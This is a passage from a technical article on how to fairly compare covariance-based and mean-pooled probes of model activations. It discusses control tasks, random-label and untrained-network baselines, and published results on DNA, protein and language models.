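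Ghorbani and colleagues found similar limits for random features in separating two classes that both have a mean of zero and differ only in covariance, which is close to the problem that covariance-based probes address. The results concern single vectors, not averages over tokens, but the covariance-based probe's token score is a quadratic of this kind. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that for random features to learn a single unit of a neural network, either their number or the size of their weights must grow exponentially with the dimension, although ordinary training can learn such a unit efficiently.

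Random products may also be too few to approximate a quadratic score. The second moment has about 3.3 million distinct entries at d = 2,560, so if the activations varied equally in all directions, 4,096 random products could capture only about 0.12% of the variance of a typical quadratic score. If the activations varied in only 90 directions, there would be 4,095 distinct products, and 4,096 random ones could express them all. Real activations lie between these extremes, so researchers should report how quickly the variance falls off across directions. This shows whether the random products could have captured much of the score's variance.

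If random products match learned ones, the learned projections were unnecessary. If they do worse, the random draw may have been poor, so a stronger baseline is needed before crediting the learned probe with anything more. One option, which requires no labels, is to sample r and s so that they are more likely to point in directions where the activations vary more. In Ghorbani and colleagues' setting, the best distribution of w for a large number of features has a covariance proportional to B, so this sampling helps when the label depends on high-variance directions and hurts when it depends on low-variance ones.

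Another option is to train a small fraction of the random vectors. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks in which some hidden units are trained and the rest stay at their random values. In one case with five input dimensions and a poorly matched initial distribution, training 4.1% of the units gave 90% of the improvement in the error bound available from training all of them. Experiments on networks of up to 15 layers showed a similar pattern in training error, with large early gains followed by small ones. The paper does not cover pooled probes or inputs with thousands of dimensions, so 4.1% is only a rough guide. The equivalent in the design above would be to train 168 of the 4,096 pairs of vectors, then twice as many, and plot how quickly the score approaches that of the learned products. However, each trained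 pair adds 5,120 weights, so 168 pairs would add 860,160, more than twice as many as the learned probe has. Starting with 16 pairs, which add 81,920 weights, would keep the number of trained weights below that of the learned probe.

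## How do control tasks work when the probe reads a whole sequence?

A random-feature expansion matches the number of features, but it doesn't measure how easily each probe memorises its training examples. Control tasks measure this by replacing the real labels with random ones that a probe can learn only by memorising. Researchers designed them for probes that label single words, so they need changes to work on whole sequences. Where no source is named, the calculations below follow from the definitions.

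### The original control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method to test whether an accurate part-of-speech probe reads the tags from the representation or has learned the tagging task itself. The control task gives each distinct word one random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real tags. If "run" draws "adjective", it is labelled an adjective in every sentence, in both training and test. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also appear in training, plus chance on the rest.

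Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A second experiment used dependency edges, where the probe must pick the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. In the control version, each distinct word randomly receives one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probes read the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and were trained on 39,832 sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

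| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real edges | Random edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | | | |
| Bilinear | | | | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. Greater capacity could easily explain the small gain on real tags. On real dependency edges, adding a hidden layer gave 3.3 points more than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information. The bilinear probe is the closest of the four to a covariance-based probe, because it multiplies the activation dimensions of one word by those of another. Even without a hidden layer, it reached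 82.4% accuracy on the random edges.

Smaller probes memorised less and were almost as accurate on real tags. Cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% on random tags, but only from 97.3% to 97.2% on real tags. Weight decay and smaller training sets also helped at some settings. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but lowered that of the tagging probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. In a covariance-based probe, the projection width k is the natural setting to reduce.

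The linear probe tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower from the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its tag. Similarly, either the mean or the second moment could make examples easier to recognise, while the other makes the property of interest easier to read.

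### Random labels are uninformative when no sequence recurs

For a probe that gives one label to a whole sequence, the direct equivalent of giving each word a random label is giving each sequence one. But a word appears many times in a corpus, whereas most datasets contain each sequence only once. The training labels then carry no information about the test labels, and every probe scores at chance regardless of its capacity. Suppose the covariance-based probe scores 90% on the real task and the mean-pooled linear probe 80%. If both score 50% on the control task, their selectivities are 40 and 30 points, and the 10-point difference is the same as the difference in their real-task accuracy.

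Several recent studies use controls of this kind. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, probed segments of time series with four classes, and their random-label probe scored at most 26.4% at any layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences, and control accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline on all three tasks. Kim and Kim call their control a sanity check on the pipeline, which is a good use for it. A score well above chance would mean that duplicates or some other leak connect the training and test sets, but a score at chance doesn't show that the probe has little capacity.

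*Cosine Misleads* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that its result is not an artefact of the probe. It gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and finds selectivity above 25 points for one set of probes. But if each question occurs only once, cross-validation never puts it in both training and test, and even a very flexible probe would score about 25% on the random answers. The mistake is easy to make because current descriptions of the method often don't mention that the same word recurs in training and test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, says only that a control task assigns random labels to inputs.

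With regression scores, subtracting the control score can inflate the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tested on short word sequences that did not appear in training. The control probe's R² was negative, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average, so selectivity exceeded the real score.

Other researchers have decided that control tasks don't apply. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probe for counting characters needs none, partly because no word appears in both training and test. This split prevents the probe from looking up a memorised word, but a flexible probe could still use shortcuts that recur across words, such as common endings. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, call control tasks "not applicable to sentence-level tasks" because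 the random behaviour is defined for words. But it can instead be defined for something else that recurs.

### Assigning the random label to a group

A control task needs a unit that appears in both training and test. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned random labels to pairs of words instead of single words, to suit a task about pairs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used positions in a text as the unit.

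Their linear probes read single activation vectors from a model's written reasoning and predicted whether copying each one into a run without written reasoning would lead the model to the correct answer. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by estimating a vector's position. One control gave all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual vectors. Position explained only a small part of the probes' success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with real labels, 0.615 with one random label per position and 0.552 with shuffled labels.

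Both controls also work for pooled probes if groups of sequences replace positions. Sequences should be grouped by whatever a probe might detect instead of the property itself, such as the author of a text, the template used to generate a prompt, or the protein in which a mutation occurs. For the protein data that ching-goodfire describes, the design would be as follows.

1. Select proteins with several labelled mutations each. The original training pool has 26 per protein on average.
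2. Toss a coin for each protein and give all its mutations the resulting label.
3. Put some of each protein's mutations in the training set and the rest in the test set. This requires a new split, because the published one keeps related proteins on the same side.
4. Train both probes on the random labels, then on the real labels with the same split.
5. Shuffle the real labels among the mutations of each protein, separately in training and test, and train both probes again.
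6. Repeat the random steps several times and average the scores.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each control probe with the penalty chosen for the real task. This measures how much the probe memorises with the settings researchers actually use. Choosing a new penalty for the random labels would measure the most it can memorise, and the two amounts may differ greatly.

The number of groups limits how precise the result can be. Suppose a probe has learned nothing about the coin tosses but makes the same prediction for all mutations of a protein. Its accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√G, where G is the number of equally sized groups. This is 1.1 percentage points for the 1,922 proteins in the original pool and 7 points for 50 proteins.

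The following accuracies are invented to show how to read the results.

| Labels | Mean-pooled linear probe | Covariance-based probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84% | 90% | 6 points |
| One coin toss per protein | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Real, shuffled within each protein | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

Here the covariance-based probe is much better at identifying proteins. Its selectivity is 5 points, against 24 for the mean-pooled linear probe. That alone doesn't explain the accuracy gap on the real task, because a probe can be able to identify proteins without using that ability. But the covariance-based probe also leads by 5 points on the shuffled labels, which a probe can predict only from each protein's share of harmful mutations. Most of its 6-point advantage on the real labels could therefore come from recognising proteins on this split.

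A lookup table is a useful baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task has no trained weights. It returns the label the word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. The protein version would predict each protein's most common training label. Its accuracy on the real task shows how well protein identity alone predicts the labels. Identity alone can be highly predictive, as Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing*, where a dictionary lookup tagged 86% of English words correctly.

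The hypothetical result would matter less for an accuracy gap measured on entirely new proteins, because recognising a training protein can't directly help with those. A real gap could remain even if the covariance-based probe had almost no selectivity on the shared-protein split.

It would also not explain why the covariance-based probe identifies proteins better. The probe may have more weights to memorise with, or the second moment may differ more between proteins than the mean does. Replacing every token with μ, as in the earlier test, can distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on the coin tosses then fell from 85% to 60%, the advantage would have come from variation within each sequence, not from the extra weights.

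The public data from ching-goodfire are enough to run all of this, and they include the mean difference vector needed for the mean-pooled half of the comparison. No published study appears to have run a group-level control task on both probes.

### Measuring how well each probe fits random labels in training

When a dataset has no suitable groups, the probe can be scored on its training examples instead of held-out ones, so no example needs to recur in the held-out data. Pimentel and colleagues shuffled labels across individual words, trained probes on them and used training accuracy as a measure of complexity. The same test for pooled probes shuffles labels across all training sequences.

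For the mean-pooled linear probe, there is a rough prediction to compare with. If a least-squares classifier with n weights fits N random, balanced labels, and no training example has unusual influence on the fit, the share of labels it gets right is about

Φ(√(n / (N − n))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 2,561 weights, this gives 60% for the smallest of the training sets that ching-goodfire used (39,736 mutations) and 55% for the largest (163,772). With 5,122 examples it gives 84%, even though, by Cover's result, half of all labellings of that many examples have a perfect linear solution. Least squares doesn't always find it.

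No such formula covers a covariance-based probe with trained projections. By the earlier count, some setting of the weights would fit almost any labelling of these training sets, but training may stop long before reaching it. Validation performance on random labels is no guide to when to stop, so the control should stop at the epoch selected for the real labels, which was between 1 and 9 for the six published probes. Training the control until its fit stops improving would show how much more the probe could have memorised.

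One can vary k, the weight decay and the width of a hidden layer on the mean until both probes fit the same share of random labels, and then compare their held-out accuracy on the real task. Unlike matching parameter counts, this accounts for redundant weights, regularisation and early stopping.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. They trained 50 networks for each combination of language, representation and task, with up to five hidden layers and widths from 32 to 1,024. For part-of-speech tags and dependency-edge labels, probes with little ability to memorise were as accurate as those with much more. The expected trade-off between accuracy and complexity appeared only when the probe had to work out the structure of the whole sentence. If a covariance-based probe kept its lead over the mean-pooled probe as k shrank and its fit to random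 labels fell, extra capacity probably wouldn't explain the lead.

A probe isn't defective just because it fits random labels well. Hewitt and Liang note that neural networks can be expressive enough to fit random noise and still work well on real tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes a related criticism of selectivity, arguing that memorising is part of knowing a language, so a measure that favours probes that memorise poorly needs a justification. The measure is justified for the two pooled probes because they differ greatly in size. The aim is to find out whether memorising could account for their accuracy gap, not to reward the probe that memorises less.

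### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question what a control task measures. It is supposed to isolate what the probe itself learns, because a representation can't contain made-up labels. If so, they argue, a probe should learn the random labels equally well from any representation. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. Their probes were a linear classifier, a small neural network and a prompt, which is a set of vectors placed before the input and trained so that the model itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

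| Model and method | Real tags | Random tag for each word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Trained, neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained, prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Reset, linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Reset, neural network | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Reset, prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

Resetting the model lowered control accuracy by 13 points for the linear classifier, 24 for the neural network and 67 for the prompt. The prompt is the worst method when judged by selectivity on the trained model, but the best when judged by its failure to learn real tags from the reset model.

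The objection is correct, but the dependence is not very surprising, because a probe has to identify the word to learn its random tag, and some representations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang used this to interpret their two ELMo layers. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

Replacing a trained network with an untrained one can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on that network, compared with 71.2% and 65.2% on ELMo's trained layers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reset model gave lower accuracy, possibly because resetting also scrambled the word vectors. All their probes trained for one epoch, so slow learning may account for part of the drop.

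Selectivity can be negative even when nothing is wrong with the probe. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative for two properties of sentence structure because the control labels, which were tied to word identity, were easier to read than the real ones. Selectivity therefore depends on the probe, the representation and the task together, so a single value can't measure capacity.

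The two pooled probes avoid part of this problem because they read the same table X. But μ and C are different summaries of X, and one may identify groups more easily than the other. A difference in control accuracy therefore still reflects both the probes' capacity and the information in their summaries, so the protein design needs the extra run with every token replaced by μ. The same objection applies to fitting random labels in training, because near-duplicate examples with opposite labels are hard to separate, and how near they are depends on the pooled features.

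### Untrained networks

A different kind of control keeps the real labels and changes the representation. If a probe scores as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that training produced useful features. An untrained network can be a strong baseline, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from one and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer.

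Methods of making a network untrained differ in what they remove. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) resets either just the layers above the word embeddings or those layers and the embeddings. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses four versions.

| Version | What a pooled probe can still use |
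|---|---|
| Randomise everything except the embeddings | Learned word vectors, mixed at random |
| Randomise all weights, keeping each matrix's mean and variance | Token identity, mixed at random |
| Return to the weights from before training | The same, at a different scale |
| Keep the trained weights but feed in new noise for every token | Sequence length and position only |

The right-hand column shows their versions applied to pooled probes. Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features. In many settings, common quality scores for these features were similar for trained and random models. One explanation they consider is that random networks largely preserve the structure of their inputs, which a pooled probe could also use. With noise inputs, any score above chance would point to sequence length or a leak in the data.

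Changes in scale affect a covariance-based probe more than a mean-pooled one, because products of activations grow or shrink faster than averages do. Researchers should therefore give the random network's weights the same variance as the trained weights, or retune the penalty for each network.

The closest published use with pooled probes is in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, by Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), including Thomas Dooms, who later helped develop the covariance-based probe. They trained small language models on synthetic stories and probed them for each story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature, using a learned weighted average of the activations. Removing attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, left 50% to 80% of the probes' relative accuracy, and fully reinitialising the models left about 40%. Training clearly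 helped, but a sizeable part of the score did not depend on it. They ran this check with only one pooling rule.

Aduah and Meyer used an untrained network as a baseline for classifying news articles in six African languages. They averaged its outputs over the text, but their probes on trained models read a single summary token. The comparison therefore changes both the network and the pooling rule, which would be a serious confound in a study of pooling.

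To compare the two pooled probes, researchers need to test each on both the trained network and a reinitialised one. Suppose, as an invented example, that replacing the mean-pooled probe with the covariance-based one raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 on the trained network and from 0.62 to 0.70 on the reinitialised network. Training improves both probes by about 0.2, but most of the 0.10 gap between them doesn't seem to depend on training, since the gap is 0.08 on the reinitialised network. It would then be hard to defend the claim that the model learned to encode the property in its covariances. That claim would be much more plausible if the gap on the reinitialised network were close to zero.

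### The same pooling on raw inputs

The simplest baseline leaves out the network. ching-goodfire audited a set of probes that use ESM-2 to predict properties of single amino acids in a protein. ESM-2 is an earlier and smaller protein model than the one used for the mutation probes. The audit compared each probe with two baselines, one that used only the amino acid's identity and one that used physical and chemical properties. All values are AUROCs.

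| Property | Probe on activations | Amino-acid identity | Physical and chemical properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active site | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.594 |
| Crosses the membrane | 0.990 | 0.702 | 0.959 |
| Binds a ligand | 0.884 | 0.651 | 0.612 |
| Forms a disulfide bond | 0.925 | 0.543 | 0.605 |

Knowing only the amino acid gives an AUROC of 0.919 for active sites, because a few amino acids, such as histidine, make up many of them. The probe reaches 0.945, so the amino acid alone gives 94% of the probe's performance above chance. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents protein function. The membrane probe has the highest score in the table, but most of that score can be obtained from physical and chemical properties, especially how strongly a stretch of protein repels water. Using only one of these baselines would have made one of the two probes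 look far more impressive. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that surface features allow, in addition to a random-label task.

These probes read one amino acid at a time, without pooling. *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025) used pooled inputs to predict how fast versions of an enzyme work. With the same averaging and random forest, activations from the protein model Ankh gave an R² of 0.312, a fixed random vector for each amino acid gave 0.178, and vectors built from a standard table of amino-acid similarity gave 0.233. The reported uncertainties ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, so this ranking is tentative.

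For the covariance-based probe, a raw-input baseline needs more care. Suppose each amino acid a has a fixed vector eₐ and makes up a share fₐ of the sequence. Then

μ = Σₐ fₐeₐ and C = Σₐ fₐeₐeₐᵀ.

Both summaries depend on the sequence only through the shares of the 20 amino acids. If the 20 amino-acid vectors are linearly independent, a mean-pooled linear probe can give each amino acid any score. A covariance-based probe without a matrix square root then gets no extra information and can compute no extra functions. Any accuracy gap on such inputs must come from training, tuning or regularisation, so comparing the probes on them is a quick test of whether the comparison is fair.

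For text, by contrast, a mean-pooled linear probe can't choose a separate score for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and d = 2,560, it has only 2,560 weights to set 50,000 scores. A covariance-based probe uses products of dimensions, which give it far more freedom to set these scores. It could therefore perform better at the embedding layer just by recognising words better. A linear classifier on word counts would test this explanation.

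For raw protein sequences, joining each amino acid's indicator vector to its neighbour's gives the second moment information that the mean lacks. The vectors then have 40 dimensions, and C contains the frequency of each of the 400 possible adjacent pairs. If the accuracy gap were as large on these inputs as on activations, counts of neighbouring amino acids might be enough to explain it.

The mutation task needs another baseline because its probe takes the difference between two proteins as input. With raw amino acid inputs, this difference is zero except at the mutated position, where it is the new amino acid's indicator vector minus the old one's. A mean-pooled linear probe can score a mutation only as one number for the new amino acid minus one for the old. A covariance-based probe can give each of the 190 pairs of amino acids its own score, but it can't distinguish a mutation from its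 reversal unless it also receives the mean. It might well perform better on these inputs, but a pattern spread across the protein couldn't explain the gain, since only one position differs.

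## What have published comparisons measured?

Three sources compare a covariance-based probe with a mean-pooled linear probe on the same activations: Goodfire for DNA, ching-goodfire for proteins, and Sarfati and colleagues for text. The covariance-based probe scored clearly higher on DNA and proteins, while the best pooling rule for text varied between models. None of the three sources mentions giving the probes equal numbers of parameters. Two other studies controlled for size, but they compared mean pooling with methods other than covariance-based probes. Their results show how much of a gap between methods can depend on the classifier and its training.

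### DNA: large relative gains in small experiments

Goodfire compared mean pooling and covariance-based pooling on NTv3, a model trained on the DNA of many species. The first task was to predict the average level of 39 genomic tracks, which are measurements along the genome such as DNA accessibility. The covariance-based features raised R², the share of variance explained, by 52.9% over mean pooling. The second task was to predict which of 763 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, apply to each gene. On this task, AUC (also called AUROC) rose by 8.4%.

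Percentage gains are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A 52.9% rise in R² could be from 0.10 to 0.15 or from 0.40 to 0.61. An 8.4% gain on a mean-pooled AUC of 0.70 would give 0.76 if the percentage is relative and 0.78 if it means percentage points. The written account also omits confidence intervals, parameter counts and how genes were divided between training and test sets. Genes come in families with similar sequences and functions, so with a random split, a probe could score higher by recognising relatives of the genes it was trained on. Goodfire describes both tests as small-scale experiments to sanity-check the method.

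For the gene-function test, Goodfire used the version of the method that trains L and R without labels, so the gain can't come from fitting the projections to the labels. It could still come from products of averages or from a readout with a different number of weights.

Goodfire later applied a covariance-based probe to Evo 2, another DNA model. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports an AUROC of 0.997 at separating harmful from harmless variants, on 839,000 single-letter changes from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their effects on health. The probe also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. Goodfire argues that mean pooling blurs features across positions but gives no mean-pooled score on these variants, so the result doesn't show the accuracy gap between the two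 kinds of probe. The dataset also mixes kinds of variant that differ greatly in how often they cause disease, so a simpler probe might do well on it too.

### Proteins: a gap of 0.05 on data that no longer exist

The early benchmark that ching-goodfire describes gives the most specific evidence for a gap. It contained 9,841 ClinVar variants in 60 genes, each changing one amino acid. The probes' input was the mutated protein's activations minus the original's, taken from layer 78 of ESM-C, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Five-fold cross-validation kept all variants of a gene in one fold, so no probe scored variants from a gene it had trained on. Mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.8820 and covariance pooling 0.9326, a gap of 0.0506. This means that, among pairs of one harmful and one harmless variant, the share ranked in the wrong order fell from 11.8% to 6.7%.

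On the same benchmark, subtracting the original protein's activations from the mutated protein's, instead of using the mutated protein's alone, raised the score by 0.0423, nearly as much as the change in pooling. Both gains also appeared with Evo 2, so neither is specific to one model. Two established predictors, AlphaMissense (0.9629) and REVEL (0.9486), scored higher than every newly trained probe.

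The two probes shared the same representation and folds but differed in almost everything else the earlier sections discuss. The covariance-based probe had trained projections and, in its published form, a matrix square root and about 67 times as many parameters. Any of the four causes could therefore have contributed to the 0.0506 difference.

The benchmark pools the scores from all five folds and computes a single AUROC, which could also have affected the gap. If the folds are equal in size and class balance, four-fifths of the positive-negative pairs compare scores from two separately trained probes. If one fold's probe gives scores that are all slightly too high, the ranking within that fold doesn't change, but the pooled AUROC falls. Pooling therefore lowers the AUROC more for a type of probe whose scores shift more between training runs. Averaging the five within-fold AUROCs would show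 whether this happened, but the benchmark's data no longer exist.

The later, larger release has public data but no mean-pooled run. In a second account of the project, ching-goodfire says that this release contains no published support for covariance pooling's advantage, and recommends running the missing comparison. The full release covers 200,913 variants and takes up 154 GB. At half precision, the mean difference vectors alone would need about 1 GB, so an ordinary computer could train the mean-pooled linear probe.

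For that run to be fair, the mean-pooled probe should average over the same 256 positions that the covariance-based probe reads, which are those where the two proteins' activations differ most in direction. ching-goodfire also advises keeping the inputs raw for both probes. But dividing each activation dimension by a constant estimated from the training set would preserve differences in size between variants, and could partly make up for the mean-pooled probe's lack of a matrix square root.

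### Language models: the best pooling rule varies

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real event would be correct. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further for forecasting. They compared mean pooling, covariance pooling with k = 64, and attention pooling, which takes a weighted average of the tokens with learned weights. Each probe used one of 36 layers and a stretch of text ending at one of seven points in the model's reasoning, so each pooling rule had 252 probes. The test set had 302 questions with ten forecasts each.

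Covariance probes ranked forecasts about as well as attention probes did, and the best result came from a covariance probe at layer 21. The covariance probes were also better calibrated than the attention probes, which were persistently overconfident. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the forecasts it rates as 70% likely to be correct are correct. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted and actual percentages across groups of forecasts. It was 0.044 for the chosen covariance probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, although the two ranked forecasts almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758).

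Better calibration doesn't require more information. Dividing an overconfident probe's raw scores by a single number fitted on validation data often corrects the overconfidence without changing the ranking. Sarfati and colleagues didn't apply this kind of correction to any probe. If they had, the attention probes might have been equally well calibrated.

They also appear to have picked the covariance probe from a grid by its score on the same 302 questions used for the headline result. The best of 252 test scores is probably somewhat inflated by luck, especially for probes with trained projections, whose scores may vary more between training runs.

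For two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they chose layers and probes on separate validation data. The training set had 11,835 forecasts on 3,945 questions, and the test set had 2,960 forecasts. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe (layer 26) had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for the mean-pooled probe they selected for practical use (layer 28). On GLM-4.5-Air, they selected an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783. A linear probe had the lowest calibration error on that model.

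The gap of 0.022 on GLM-4.7-Flash is less than half the gap on proteins. It arose even though the mean-pooled probe trained for up to 80 passes through the data, compared with 3 for the covariance-based probe. Because their batch sizes differed, this amounts to at most about 3,760 updates compared with 1,110. However, stopping early can act as a regulariser, so the shorter training may have helped the covariance-based probe. The model's reasoning often contains a draft of its answer, so part of the gap could reflect how well each probe extracts information from that draft. Sarfati and colleagues give confidence intervals for the difference between a probe and the model's stated confidence, but not for the difference between two pooling rules.

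They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored near chance. This is evidence against a leak but doesn't measure capacity.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a covariance-based probe on language models, but their linear probes read only the last token. Comparing the two kinds of probe would therefore mix the effect of using the second moment with the effect of reading more tokens. The covariance-based probe is also much larger. For a model with d = 4,096, it has 3,178,881 parameters, about 129 times as many as the six linear probes combined (24,582, with one probe per layer). Six two-layer networks, each reading the last token at one layer, have 6,294,534 in total, about twice as many as the covariance-based probe.

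Their design would make a nested comparison easy, because the readout already receives a projection of the mean. Without the covariance branch, the score is linear in the average of the normalised activations from all six layers. That smaller probe would have 1,572,993 parameters, although 24,577 would be enough to express the same functions. Training it with the same settings would show what the covariance branch adds.

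### A matrix method whose lead depends on the classifier

*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (Konior, Quemy and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed checks on a related method. This method also summarises a text as a matrix, but not by averaging products of activations. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small network, without labels, to compress each token's 768 activations from layer 9 of BERT into 64 numbers.
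2. For each token, compute the Jacobian J, a 64 × 768 table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Multiply J by its transpose and invert the result, after adding a small constant to keep the inversion stable.
3. Combine the tokens' 64 × 64 matrices with a Fréchet mean, the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them. The distance depends on ratios, so for 1 × 1 matrices this is the geometric mean. The numbers 1 and 9 give 3, not 5.
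4. Convert the combined matrix into 2,080 features and fit a logistic regression.

If the small network were linear, J would be the same for every token and the matrix would contain no information about the text. Everything the method detects therefore comes from a nonlinear function of each token.

The comparison used 3,000 sentences labelled as grammatical or not (CoLA), 3,000 commonsense claims labelled true or false (CREAK), and 2,490 pairs of texts labelled by whether one implies the other (RTE). The table gives AUCs averaged over five folds and two seeds.

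| Features | Number | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the activations | 768 | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Matrix method | 2,080 | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Matrix method with an untrained network | 2,080 | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Mean of the trained network's 64 outputs | 64 | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.630 |
| Matrix features with the mean's classifier | 2,080 | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.592 |

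The matrix method beat mean pooling by about 0.04 to 0.05 on all three tasks. More than half of that lead remained when the network was untrained, and Konior and colleagues conclude that the lead comes mostly from how the method combines tokens.

The fourth row weakens this conclusion. It uses no matrices, only an ordinary average of the small network's outputs, yet it recovers almost half of the lead on CoLA and CREAK and nearly all of it on RTE. One explanation is that any suitable nonlinear function before averaging helps. Another is that 64 features overfit less than 768. Each CoLA or CREAK fold had only 2,400 training sentences, and Konior and colleagues describe their logistic regression as having no regularisation. (They also say that they used the software's default settings, which normally include a penalty, so it is unclear how much the baseline overfitted.)

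The last row is the most informative. For the main result, the classifier did not rescale the matrix features, while the mean-pooled features were standardised first. When both sets of features went through the same standardised classifier, the matrix features' lead shrank to 0.009 on CoLA and 0.001 on RTE, and on CREAK they scored 0.031 lower than the mean-pooled features. Konior and colleagues conclude that the number of features does not explain the lead, because nearly three times as many features gave no consistent benefit. But changing the classifier lowered the matrix features' scores by between 0.040 and 0.070, which is comparable to the whole lead.

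The matrix features may still contain extra information despite this result. With 2,080 features and about 2,000 to 2,400 training examples, the second classifier had about as many weights as examples, so even informative features could do badly. Standardising also gives noisy, low-variance features as much influence as the others. Choosing the penalty and scaling separately for each set of features would make the comparison fairer, and the same applies to covariance-based probes.

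### Matching size by repeating the mean

*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to feed activations from five frozen models of EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp, to a linear classifier, and uses a simple method to match parameter counts. Flattening places every token's vector side by side instead of averaging them. This is possible for EEG segments of fixed length, but not for genes or conversations of varying length. With T tokens, flattening gives the classifier T times as many weights as mean pooling does.

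The mean-tile control repeats the average vector until it has as many entries as the flattened input. Flattening had the highest average accuracy across four tasks for every model. The best two models reached 0.725 and 0.711, close to the 0.741 of a small network trained from scratch. Mean-tile improved several models but did not reproduce the gain from flattening, so the number of weights alone did not explain that gain.

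Mean-tile doesn't let the probe represent any new functions, because the weights on the copies of each dimension add up to a single weight. It can still change the result through training. The weight on every copy receives the same update, so the combined weight moves T times as far at each step. This resembles a higher learning rate, which probably explains why several models improved.

Running the same control against a covariance-based probe would take little compute. With d = 2,560, repeating the mean 130 times gives 332,801 parameters, close to the 331,777 of a one-output probe with k = 64. This would be a weaker test than a hidden layer of the same size, because repeating the mean can change how the probe trains but doesn't make it more flexible. Širca and colleagues did not test a covariance-based probe. Flattening preserves which channel and moment each token came from, so their result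 does not show that second-order information would help.

### How the split can create or hide a gap

How researchers split their data can change an accuracy gap as much as the choice of classifier. A blocked split keeps related examples together, in either the training set or the test set. Without one, a probe can do well by recognising test examples related to its training examples, and the gap between two probes may measure which one does this better.

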